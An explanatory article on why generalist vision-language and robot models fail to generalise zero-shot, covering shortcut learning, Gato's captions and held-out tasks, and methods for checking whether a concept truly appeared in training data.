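# Zero-shot generalisation failures in multi-task and multimodal AI models

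## Generalist models, zero-shot tasks and concept categories

A generalist model is a single neural network that uses one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to do many different tasks, often with several kinds of input. It may describe a photograph, hold a conversation, play a video game and move a robot arm. Developers build such models partly in the hope that training on many tasks will carry over to tasks outside the training data, which researchers call zero-shot generalisation. It often does, but when it does not, the failure can be hard to spot because the output still looks competent. For example, the model may write a fluent caption that mentions an object missing from the picture, write a caption vague enough to fit many pictures, or move a robot arm smoothly towards the wrong object.

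The two kinds of generalist model that matter most for these failures are vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, and vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce robot movements. In robotics, a policy is any rule or network that chooses the next action from camera and sensor data, so a vision-language-action model is a policy.

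### How one network can caption, chat and move an arm

Most of these systems use the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which for text are short pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. To use it for tasks other than writing, engineers have to convert other kinds of data into tokens too.

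Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, set out an unusually plain recipe for this with their model Gato, which they trained on 604 tasks. Text becomes word pieces from a list of 32,000. A photograph becomes a row of squares, 16 by 16 pixels each, in reading order, and a small network converts each square into a set of numbers that the transformer can process alongside the words. A joint torque, the turning force at one of a robot's joints, becomes a value between −1 and 1, which then falls into one of 1,024 equal bins. The bins have numbers from 32,000 upwards, so they cannot clash with the word pieces. Everything ends up in one long row, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

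loss = −Σ m(i) · log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

The term p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The mask m(i) is 1 where that token is text or an action, and 0 where it belongs to an image or a sensor reading. Gato therefore never learns to predict images and uses them only as evidence for the next word or movement. The loss does not depend on which part of the image supplied that evidence, so it does not penalise a shortcut that predicts the token equally well.

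The model runs in a loop. For a caption, the network picks a word piece, adds it to the row and repeats. For a robot arm, it picks one token for each number in the motor command, and software converts the bins back into numbers. The arm then moves, the camera sends a new image and the loop starts again.

To build Google DeepMind's RT-2, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took vision-language models that could already answer questions about images and trained them further on robot recordings written as questions and answers. The question was what action the robot should take to carry out an instruction, and the answer was a string of whole numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", which encoded how far to shift and turn the gripper and how wide to open it. Each continuous quantity had 256 possible values.

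Next-token prediction describes captioning and chat well, but it only partly describes newer robot models. According to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026), early vision-language-action models predict action tokens, while more recent ones pass features from the vision-language model to a separate component that generates continuous movements.

### Zero-shot, few-shot, fine-tuned, held-out

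Suppose the task is to look at a photograph of a kitchen table and say whether the cup on it is upside down.

In a zero-shot test, the model receives the photograph and the question, with no solved examples. In a few-shot test, the prompt first gives some other photographs with the right answers. Neither test changes the model's weights. In fine-tuning, a developer changes them by training the model further on, say, a thousand labelled cup photographs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, placed these settings on a spectrum by how much task-specific data each needs. Its few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples, while fine-tuning usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands.

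Now suppose the developer keeps 200 of the thousand photographs out of training and uses them as a test. Those 200 are held-out. If all thousand show the same white mugs in the same kitchen, the test is also in-distribution, meaning that the test items were collected from the same source and in the same way as the training items. A photograph of an enamel mug on a camping table, taken by torchlight, would be out-of-distribution.

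These terms are easily confused. The held-out test is not zero-shot for the fine-tuned model, because the pictures are new but the task is familiar. The opposite mistake, assuming that a task is new to a model because the prompt contains no examples, is probably more common. A model can answer the cup question without examples in its prompt and still have seen thousands of questions about overturned cups in pretraining, the long first round of training on data from the web. Brown and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that "zero-shot" was ambiguous, since some researchers used it for any method that doesn't change the model's weights, even with demonstrations in the prompt. They also left open whether a model learns a new task when it reads the prompt or only recognises one from training. The strict sense, which is the useful one for testing, requires that the model get no training examples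 or demonstrations of the task, in fine-tuning or in the prompt. How new the task is relative to everything in pretraining is a matter of degree and needs a separate check.

Zero-shot tests can also be unfair to the model. Brown and colleagues noted that even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash might not know what format to use or what to include. Similarly, if a model asked about a cup's orientation replies that the rim is touching the table, a scorer that accepts only "yes" or "no" will record a failure that reflects the wording of the question more than the model's understanding of cups.

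### Where zero-shot testing came from

*Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) describes an early computer vision test of whether a system could recognise an animal without any training images of it. The researchers used a table rating 50 kinds of animal on 85 attributes and collected over 30,000 photographs of those animals. The system learned to detect attributes such as colour and shape from photographs of some animals, then identified others from their listed attributes alone.

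Hand-made lists cover only a limited range of concepts. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced them with 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. Their model, CLIP, learned to match each image in a batch with its text. To classify a new photograph, it compares the image with a sentence for each candidate label, such as "A photo of a dog", and chooses the closest. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million training examples. The best earlier attempt of this kind reached 11.5%.

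In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei and Bosma (2021) fine-tuned a language model on more than 60 datasets rephrased as written instructions, then tested it on types of task they had left out of the fine-tuning. The model beat zero-shot GPT-3, which is larger, on 20 of 25 datasets. In *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), the roboticist Eric Jang argued for training robot policies the same way, on many tasks described in words, and then asking for a task that was not among them.

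The meaning of "zero-shot" has changed over time. For Lampert and colleagues, it meant that the class of object was new. Radford and colleagues deliberately extended the term to new datasets, but acknowledged that on some of these a zero-shot score measures robustness to a different kind of image more than the ability to do a new task. For Wei and Bosma, it meant that the type of task was new. A claim of zero-shot success is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these was new.

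### Concept categories and shortcuts

One reason to expect a model to succeed on a new task is that it has the concepts the task needs. A concept category is a class such as "cup", "on top of" or "throwing", whose members can look very different. For example, a paper espresso cup and a steel camping mug differ in colour, texture and outline.

A model with a grasp of "cup" should be able to do several things that a model with a mere list of familiar cups could not:

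- recognise odd members, such as a collapsible silicone cup or a cup photographed from directly above
- reject lookalikes, such as a plant pot of the same shape or a picture of a mug printed on a tea towel
- combine the category with others, so that "the cup on top of the book" and "the book on top of the cup" lead to different answers
- act on it, for instance by lifting a full cup with its rim upwards.

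These abilities usually occur together in people, but a model can have one without the others, so a test of one is weak evidence about the rest. For example, RT-2 could use knowledge from the web to select a rock as an improvised hammer, but Brohan and colleagues reported that its physical skills stayed within the range of those in the robot data.

The rival explanation for a correct answer is that the model used a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. In the standard example, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018, *Recognition in Terra Incognita*) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

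Suppose 95 of every 100 cow photographs in a training set have grass in them, and photographs of other things almost never do. A rule that detects cows by their bodies will do well. A rule that detects grass and outputs "cow" will be right on about 95% of the cow photographs, and it will do just as well on held-out photographs from the same source, because grass accompanies cows there too. In-distribution tests therefore can't separate the two rules with any confidence, but pictures of cows without grass, or of grass without cows, can. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to define a shortcut as a decision rule that passes in-distribution tests but fails out-of-distribution ones, while the intended rule passes both. The paper also notes that a network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

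Beery and colleagues' camera-trap experiment is stronger evidence than their handful of cow photographs, which prove little by themselves. Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. The researchers trained a classifier on images from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on other images from those sites and on images of the same species from nine new sites in the region. The error rate was 19% at the old sites and 41% at the new ones. Background cannot explain the whole increase. When the researchers cropped each image to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, error rates fell at both sets of sites, but the rate at the new sites was still more than double that at the old ones, almost 20% compared with 8%. Lighting and camera angle also change from site to site, and a classifier can rely on those too.

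Newer models trained on much more of the web than those older systems still have this problem, at least those that researchers have tested in this way. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 real questions about pictures that contain a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. All 15 vision-language models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, though the same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The below-chance scores partly reflect how the questions were selected, since they came from a pool that GPT-4o, one of the 15, had already answered wrongly. The result therefore seems more useful as evidence that models share many of their shortcuts than as an estimate of how often shortcuts mislead them.

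Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, avoided that selection problem by making the misleading pictures themselves. They digitally erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked the model whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same picture. The extra error on the erased object measures how much the model relies on the scene. Across 18 models, a model's rank on questions about random objects was almost unrelated to its rank on absent objects that the scene suggests (a correlation of −0.15). A good general score therefore does not rule out the grass rule, though all the models were open ones and the figures may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

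Policies also learn shortcuts. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) discusses the cow example alongside a network that learns to drive by imitation. The right driving action is usually the same as the one a moment before, so copying the last action fits the training data well, but the car then fails to respond when the road changes.

### Wrong captions and shallow captions

Captions can be wrong or shallow, two faults that people often lump together as bad captions. A wrong caption contains something false. "A cow grazing in a green field" would be wrong for the beach photograph, and the field would be a hallucination, a statement about something that is not in the image. A shallow caption is true but leaves out most of what matters. The recognition service's five labels for the photograph are a clear example. They are no person, water, beach, outdoors and seashore, and they omit the large animal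 in the middle of the picture.

Wrong statements and shallow captions can both arise when a model relies on the scene, since it may add things that usually belong there or omit things that don't. They still need different tests. To find wrong statements, a tester checks each claim in the caption against the image. To find shallowness, the tester must first decide what the caption should mention, which depends on its purpose. A farmer looking for a lost cow needs different details from an editor choosing a holiday picture. A caption such as "an outdoor scene" gets full marks if the score counts only false statements. Counting only expected items rewards a model for listing everything likely to be on a beach, whether or not it is there.

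The cause of a shallow caption is also hard to identify. The model might have omitted the cow because it failed to detect the animal, or only because its training captions were short and general. A follow-up question ("Is there an animal in the picture?") helps to distinguish these causes. Even a correct and detailed caption doesn't prove that the model used the image, since Geirhos and colleagues point out that networks can produce a plausible caption without doing so.

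### The order of work

These points suggest an order for running or judging a test of a generalist model. The first step is to check that the task is new to the model, because if questions about overturned cups were common in the training data, a high score shows only that the model has learned a familiar task. The second is to check for pairs of items in which the concept and the shortcut lead to different answers, like the cow on the beach and the empty pasture. The third is to decide how to score the captions or movements, since a precise score is of little use if the items can't show whether the model used the concept or the shortcut. The fourth is to trace the causes of errors, because the same wrong answer can start in the image processing, the wording of the instruction, the training captions or, for a robot, the motor control. Conclusions about understanding, or about artificial general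 intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could match people across most intellectual tasks, come last because they depend on every earlier step.

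## What Gato's captions and unfamiliar tasks showed

DeepMind announced Gato in May 2022, and much stronger models have appeared since. It is still a good case study because Reed and colleagues published its weak captions and failed transfer experiments alongside its successes, with enough detail to work out what each test measured. Few of the tests were strictly zero-shot.

### What "half the expert score" means

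Gato has about 1.2 billion weights. Reed and colleagues count 596 of its 604 tasks as control tasks, meaning video games, simulated robots and a real robot arm. The other eight are datasets of text and images. Gato's context length, the most it can take in at once, is 1,024 tokens.

Gato learned control by imitation. For most of the games and simulated tasks, the researchers trained a separate agent by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. They recorded what that agent did and trained Gato to predict the recorded actions, so Gato did no trial and error itself. Each Atari agent, for example, was trained on one game for 200 million steps and produced about 20,000 recorded episodes.

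The headline result is that Gato scored above 50% of the expert level on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. The scale runs from a policy that acts at random (0%) to the agent that supplied the recordings (100%):

score = 100 × (Gato − random) / (expert − random)

If random play earns 10 points in a game and the expert earns 110, Gato needs 60 points to reach 50%. The researchers averaged Gato's scores over 50 runs of each simulated task.

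Gato had trained on all of these tasks, so the result shows how many skills one network can learn, but not how it performs on a new task. The "expert" agents also varied widely in quality. DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D world, accounts for 254 of the tasks, over 40% of the total. The expert agent for these levels had trained on only 18 tasks, and the researchers recorded it on every level without further training. Half of its score may be easy to reach on some of them. The standard was much higher in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, where a scripted program with extra information supplied optimal solutions. Gato still scored above 80% on nearly every BabyAI level.

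Sharing one network among so many tasks may have hurt Gato's performance. Gato reached the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a model of the same size trained only on Atari reached it on 44 of 51.

### Thirty captions

The evidence on captioning is a figure showing ten photographs with three Gato captions each. The photographs come from MS-COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes with captions written by people. Because Reed and colleagues used the first several held-out images and the first three captions the model produced for each, the figure is better evidence of typical behaviour than their sample dialogues, which they picked by hand. But thirty captions are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, and the researchers gave no overall captioning score.

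The model drew each word piece at random, at a temperature of 0.9. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If the network gives token i a raw score zᵢ, the chance of drawing it is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature T close to 0, sampling almost always picks the most likely token. At T = 1, it follows the network's own probabilities, and at T = 0.9 it shifts slightly towards the likelier tokens. A strange caption is therefore one of many possible samples, and may not be the one the network gave the highest probability.

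Gato's first caption for the first photograph was "Man biting a kite while standing on a construction site". Its second was "a big truck in the middle of a road", and its third described a truck with a kite painted on its back, parked near rocks.

The first caption is fluent but wrong. Neither of the others mentions a man or a construction site. The word "kite" appears in two of the three, so the network may have misidentified something on the truck as a kite, which one sample described as a painting and another as something a man was biting.

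The second caption is shallow. Even if the picture does show a truck on a road, the caption would fit thousands of other photographs and leaves out whatever made this truck worth photographing. It is also the least likely of the three to be wrong, because it gives the fewest details.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave an independent description of the baseball photograph in the 2022 Scientific American article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*. The picture shows a pitcher who has just thrown the ball, and no other players. Gato's first caption, about a player pitching a ball, is correct. The second, "A man throwing a baseball at a pitcher on a baseball field", correctly describes a throw but makes the pitcher the target. The third adds a batter and a catcher. Both are normally nearby when someone pitches, so this looks like the kind of hallucination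 that a scene-based shortcut produces.

Three captions are too few to support Marcus's conclusion in Scientific American that the system had no idea what was in the picture beyond rough approximations from similar images. The rest of the figure suggests that Gato identified the type of scene fairly reliably but partly guessed at objects, numbers and roles. For most of the photographs, all three captions agree on the general subject, such as horses, the sea, or children or boys eating pizza. Since each caption was a separate draw, that agreement most likely came from the image. The details vary much more. One man is holding a plate of food in the first caption, a banana in the second and a slice of cake in the third. The captions for another photograph mention either one horse or two.

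Any tester can easily check a model's captions by comparing several for the same image. Details that differ between captions are unreliable, but agreement does not prove that a detail is true, because the same shortcut can produce the same mistake in every caption.

Gato made these errors on a task it had been trained to do. Reed and colleagues list MS-COCO captions among the training datasets, so the training data included both the task and this style of photograph, though not the ten photographs themselves. The errors show that Gato captioned poorly even on in-distribution inputs. They are often cited as failures to generalise, but they can't show how well the model would perform on a kind of task that was not in its training data.

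### Four held-out control tasks

To test Gato on unfamiliar tasks, the researchers kept all data for four tasks out of pretraining. These were swinging a hinged pole upright by moving a cart, an assembly task for a simulated robot arm from the Meta-World collection, collecting apples in DeepMind Lab, and playing the Atari game *Boxing*. The training data still included other tasks from each of these four families.

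Reed and colleagues wanted to test Gato few-shot by putting demonstrations of a new task in the prompt, but the demonstrations were too long. If an image takes about 20 tokens, a context of 1,024 tokens holds roughly 50 frames, and fewer once the actions are included. The researchers judged that too little to be informative, so they fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of each task instead. Their results on the four tasks therefore measure how quickly Gato adapts with further training, not whether it can control an unfamiliar task zero-shot.

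In the revised paper of November 2022, Reed and colleagues added a short remark that demonstrations in the prompt gave no significant improvement in early trials in new environments. Gato did use prompts on familiar tasks, where part of a demonstration indicated which task to do. Identifying a known task from a prompt is much easier than learning a new one from it.

The fine-tuning experiment compared four models: one pretrained on all the data, one only on the same family of tasks, one only on text and images, and one that started from random weights with no pretraining. To save computing time, all four had 364 million weights, about a third of Gato's size.

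| Held-out task | Pretrained on everything | Pretrained on same family only | Pretrained on text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | Best result | Second best | No better than random weights |
| Assembly | Best result, by a smaller margin | Second best | Worse than random weights |
| Collecting apples | No better than same family only | Close to the maximum reward of 19 | Some benefit |
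| *Boxing* | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

Pretraining on related tasks helped with three of the four held-out tasks. Pretraining on text and images helped only with the apple task. The researchers suggest that DeepMind Lab's scenes look fairly natural, so features learned from photographs may carry over. Pretraining failed on *Boxing*, where the model that started from random weights seemed to do better than every pretrained one. The researchers explain this by saying that the game's images look very unlike the rest of the data. That is plausible, but the training data included other Atari games, and they didn't help either. Earlier work they cite found that Atari games also differ from one another in controls and strategy. With only one held-out Atari game, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

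During each fine-tuning run, the researchers tested the model every 100 steps, smoothed the scores over five tests and reported the highest value. Taking the maximum favours scores that are high by chance, so the absolute scores are probably somewhat too high. The comparison between starting points should be less affected, since the same rule applied to all of them.

The researchers did not report how well the model predicted held-out recordings, because they found that this did not correlate well with its scores on held-out tasks. A model can predict most of an expert's actions and still fail when it has to act, so a tester needs to run the policy on the task.

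### New shapes and a new stacking order

The robot tests come closer to a zero-shot result. In the RGB Stacking benchmark, an arm has to put a red block on a blue one while a green block lies nearby as a distraction. The blocks have awkward shapes, and five sets of three shapes never appear in the training data. Reed and colleagues ran 200 trials on the real robot with each set, without fine-tuning. Gato succeeded in 50.2% of trials, compared with 49% for a baseline trained only on this task.

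With 1,000 trials, the standard error of Gato's average is about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is too small to mean anything. Gato's results also varied widely between sets of shapes, from 24.5% on the hardest to 76.5% on the easiest.

A second benchmark, Skill Mastery, uses the same test shapes but allows them in training. An earlier version of Gato scored 75.6% on it, and the single-task baseline scored 74.6%. Both models scored about 25 points lower when the shapes were unfamiliar. The comparison is rough because Gato's design changed between the two tests, but it provides no evidence that training on hundreds of other tasks made the arm better at handling new shapes. It shows that one network could learn all those tasks and still match a single-task model at stacking.

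The most impressive result came from a new goal, putting the blue block on the green one. All the robot data in pretraining showed red on blue. The researchers collected 500 demonstrations on the real arm, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned Gato on them with some simulated demonstrations mixed in. Gato then succeeded in 60% of trials. A model trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded in 0.5% (1 of 200).

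Pretraining clearly mattered a great deal here, but after 500 demonstrations the task was no longer zero-shot. The scratch model consistently moved towards the blue block and sometimes got it on top of the green one, but almost never completed a stable stack. It had apparently learned which block to move but not the motor skill to finish, and Gato could have learned that skill from thousands of red-on-blue episodes. The researchers would have needed a third model, pretrained on stacking alone, to show that the games, text and photographs contributed anything.

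Reed and colleagues ran a similar comparison in simulation, using the unfamiliar shapes. The model pretrained only on the same kind of task did best overall. A model pretrained only on the DeepMind Control Suite, the family of simulated physics tasks that includes the pole-swinging one, beat the standard model both without fine-tuning and with a lot of it. The researchers took this as a sign that Gato may not use what it learned from text when it adapts to robot tasks.

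### One generalist or many stored skills

Results like these led some readers to doubt that Gato was a generalist in any strong sense. The most detailed criticism appeared within days on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In *Gato's Generalisation*, Sourbut (2022) played devil's advocate and argued that Gato was best understood as distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of others. On this view, Gato is about as general as the collection of expert agents whose play it copied, and what is new is that so many of them fit into one set of weights.

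Sourbut also guessed at how this might work inside the network. Different tasks produce recognisably different sequences of tokens. A game frame arrives as a block of image squares followed by a button press, whereas many simulated robot tasks arrive as a list of joint positions with no image. The early layers could use these differences to identify the task and switch on behaviour that the network had learned more or less separately for it. Sourbut labelled all of this as speculation, and the separate storage of behaviours as the most speculative part.

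If the guess is right, an unfamiliar task whose signature resembles a familiar one would trigger the familiar skill, and the model would smoothly carry out the wrong task. Reed and colleagues describe a related hazard in the Gato paper. Because the model's own actions go back into its context, one action that suits a different task makes further actions from that task more likely. They used demonstrations as prompts partly to prevent this where several tasks look alike. They could not do so on the real robot, because they had to cut the context to a single time step to keep up with an arm that needs 20 commands a second.

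The post proposed several experiments:

- hold out more than four tasks, including more than one Atari game, and try some that are truly unlike the training data
- compare Gato's size and running cost with those of the experts it copied
- repeat the pretraining without any images, to see whether the benefit of "text and images" comes only from better image processing
- train a simple classifier to identify the task from the activity in each layer, and check how early it succeeds.

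A reader who commented under *Gato’s Generalisation* asked for the obvious addition, a test of the held-out tasks with no fine-tuning.

The November revision supplied some evidence on the last of the four proposals. Reed and colleagues plotted the network's internal representations and found that they cluster by task. This fits the signature hypothesis, but clustering would be expected anyway. Any network that does many tasks has to represent which one it is doing, and the inputs differ so much that they might form clusters before the network processes them. Evidence that skills are stored separately would have to come from intervention. For example, the idea would look much stronger if researchers could disable the parts of the network that matter for one game without harming similar games. Later studies of robot policies have looked for stored behaviours more directly.

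The fine-tuning results give mixed support to the distillation view. If Gato were only a collection of separate experts, combining them in one network would bring no benefit. Yet on the pole and assembly tasks, pretraining on everything beat pretraining only on tasks from the same family, so some knowledge did transfer between families. Sourbut accepts that transfer happens between closely related tasks, but expects it to come from shared ways of representing the input rather than from a general ability to plan. The results lack a comparison between Gato and the existing expert closest to the new task, with both fine-tuned on that task. "Distillation" also describes only the control tasks well, since the photographs and text came from people and there was no expert network to copy.

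Gato's small size is the main reason not to generalise too far from its failures. DeepMind kept it small enough to run at the speed the robot needed, which made it smaller than GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Control tasks took up about 85% of the training mix, leaving little for captions. Reed and colleagues compared versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and the larger ones did consistently better after the same amount of training. In simulated stacking, the larger ones also tended to need fewer demonstrations to adapt, although the middle-sized model got worse when given only one. With only three sizes, and only familiar tasks in the main comparison, this was weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks. The comparison still became part of a public argument over whether scale alone would lead to AGI, a claim Marcus disputed in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*.

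Later developers have mostly not repeated Gato's approach of training one small network on everything from the start. In 2025, for instance, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues adapted an existing text-and-image model to games, robots and other control tasks (*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*). Such a model starts with far more knowledge than Gato had, but it is harder to test on unfamiliar tasks. Gato's developers could list their control tasks and remove four from training, whereas no such list exists for a model first trained on a large part of the web.

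## Checking that a task is really unseen

A tester who has no list of a model's training tasks needs other evidence that a task is unseen. The tester first has to specify what is new, since "unseen" can apply to the photograph, the object in it, the question, or the machine that acts on the answer.

The steps below go roughly from least to most new. They assume a model whose training included many photographs of ordinary mugs, with questions about whether each mug was upside down.

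| What is new | Example | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A new photograph of a white mug from the training set's kitchen | The mug, the kitchen and the question |
| Object | An enamel mug that appears in no training image | Mugs as a class |
| Combination | A mug on a saddle, after training on mugs and on saddles but never on both together | Each object separately |
| Category | A kind of drinking vessel that appears nowhere in the training data | Other vessels |
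| Task | Predicting whether the mug would spill if someone pulled the tablecloth | Mugs, tables and cloths |
| Output format | Giving the pixel coordinates of the rim, after training on written answers only | The mug and its rim |
| Robot body | Lifting the mug with a type of arm that is absent from the training data | The movement, if another arm made it in training |

The seven steps are not ordered by difficulty. A model may handle the mug on the saddle easily and then fail the coordinates question because it writes the two numbers in the wrong order. A task that is new at one step also isn't necessarily new at the others. Gato's captions were new only at the first step, since captioning was a trained task. In LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, the training and test tasks overlap. Anyone claiming zero-shot success should therefore report whether the task was new at each of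 the seven steps.

### Counting concepts in open training data

When the training data are public, a tester can search them. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, did this for 4,029 concepts, which they took from the class names, captions and prompts of 27 standard test sets. Most were objects, but the list also included places and actions such as brushing teeth. They counted each concept in three steps:

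1. Software reduced the words in every training caption to their dictionary form, so that "mugs" counted as "mug", and indexed them. For a concept of several words, a caption had to contain all of them.
2. An image-tagging network called RAM++ estimated the probability that each concept was present in each training image. The researchers used a threshold of 0.7.
3. They kept only the image-caption pairs in which both the caption and the image matched.

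The third step matters because web captions often don't describe their images. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the image and caption had no concept in common.

Counts of this kind tend to be too low, because the researchers set the threshold to avoid false matches even though this misses some true ones. Keyword searches tend to give counts that are too high. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched the captions of LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-caption pairs, for phrases such as "right of", which also matches "right of way". After checking 100 matches for each skill by hand, they cut their estimate for spatial language from 0.3% of captions to 0.1%, and for counting from 8.8% to 1.7%. Any audit should include a hand check like this one.

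### What each further gain costs

Udandarao and colleagues compared their counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate pictures from text. The training datasets ranged from 3 million to 400 million pairs. Across model types, sizes and datasets, performance rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(f)

Here f is the number of training pairs that contain the concept, b is the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in f, and a is the accuracy the line gives when f is 1.

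Suppose an invented model's percentage accuracy on a concept is 20 + 10 × log₁₀(n), where n is the number of training pairs containing that concept. With 100 pairs, accuracy is 20 + 10 × 2 = 40%. Each further ten points takes ten times as many pairs, so 50% takes 1,000, 60% takes 10,000 and 70% takes 100,000. A single extra point always takes about 26% more pairs (10^0.1 ≈ 1.26), which is about 26 more for a concept with 100 and 2,600 more for a concept with 10,000.

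The formula summarises averages over many concepts. It is undefined at f = 0 and must fail as accuracy approaches 100%. Some measured curves also dip at high counts, perhaps because very common words such as "watch" and "bear" have several meanings.

The measured accuracies for three of the CLIP models, in per cent, were:

| Matches in the training data | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
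|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 3 million pairs | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| Trained on 400 million pairs, smaller model | 47.4 | 46.4 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
| Trained on 400 million pairs, larger model | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

Accuracy rises with the number of matches in every row, but the rows differ greatly. On concepts with one to ten matches, the first model scores about 14% and the third about 59%. The comparison is rough because each dataset has its own set of rare concepts. Still, it suggests that much of a large model's accuracy on rare concepts comes from training on other things, which is a form of generalisation.

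A high count might matter only because it makes contamination more likely, where the training data contain the test items or near-copies of them. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues examined a model trained on a set of 200 million pairs minus the 50 million most similar to the test images. Accuracy fell substantially, so the similar images had helped, but the log-linear trend remained.

Common concepts may also be easier. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) comes closer to a causal test because its CLIP-type model was shown rare concepts more often during training. The model did better on those concepts than a baseline trained on twice as many samples, with almost no loss on common ones. The log-linear pattern reappeared, but some classes did not fit it, including a few common ones with low accuracy.

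### Concepts with a count of zero

Udandarao and colleagues left concepts with a count of zero, which should be the clearest cases of unseen concepts, out of their main plots and reported them separately because the counts are noisy. With the 3-million-pair dataset, zero-count concepts did much worse than those with a few matches. With the 400-million-pair dataset, LAION-400M, the two groups did about equally well. The zero-count concepts scored 47% to 60%, far above guessing, since most of the test sets have dozens or hundreds of classes.

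The larger models may be recognising classes that were absent from their training data. But a good part of the result is probably due to examples that the search missed. The tagger may have overlooked them, or their captions may have used another name for the class. A count of zero therefore means only that the search found no examples. Before calling a class unseen, a tester should at least search for synonyms and look through near misses.

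Removing a concept from the training data gives much better evidence that a task is unseen. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) does this for models that both interpret and generate simple computer-drawn scenes. The researchers deleted one concept, such as a colour, shape or number of objects, from the training data for one of these abilities. Low-level concepts failed to transfer zero-shot in either direction, while structural concepts transferred from interpreting images to generating them. This method ensures that the tested task is unseen, but the scenes are far simpler than real images, and retraining a large model for every concept would be very expensive.

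Udandarao and colleagues chose an easier option, a test set of rare concepts called Let It Wag!, which has 130,000 photographs of 290 concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The median concept had about 98 matches in LAION-400M, so the concepts are rare, but most are not unseen. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on these photographs than on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 45.3% for the largest OpenAI model tested, and from 83.4% to 67.3% for a model about twice its size trained on other data. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because many of the concepts are bird species and aircraft types that would be hard to tell apart even if they were common in the training data.

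### Familiar parts in unfamiliar pairs

Mugs and saddles can each appear thousands of times in a model's training data without ever appearing together. Two studies from 2025 appear to reach different conclusions about such cases.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected everyday photographs whose objects had each occurred in the training data, but never all in the same pair. CLIP models matched these photographs with their captions almost as well as they matched familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' separate counts predicted success:

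f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

A rare object lowers the geometric mean of a pair's match counts much more than it lowers the ordinary average. If one object has a million matches and the other has 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000.

The definition of "unseen" was lenient for images with many objects. A photograph of a mug, a lamp, a dog and a window counted as new if the four had never appeared together in training, even if every pair of them had. When the task was to find the caption for a given image, 89% to 98% of the test items counted as new combinations.

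Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how unusual each pair was with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

If "mug" occurs in one caption in 100 and "saddle" in one in 1,000, they would appear together by chance in one caption in 100,000. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive if they appear together more often than that and negative if less often. It therefore measures how rare the pair is after accounting for how rare each word is.

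Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures of pairs of objects and asked a CLIP model to classify one object in each. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Image generators could contribute to this gap by drawing unusual pairs badly, but the gap was still 10 points when Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of the second object onto a real photograph of the first. Larger CLIP models narrowed the gap on the generated pictures only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses CLIP to process images, had gaps of about 15 points on open-ended questions about photographs.

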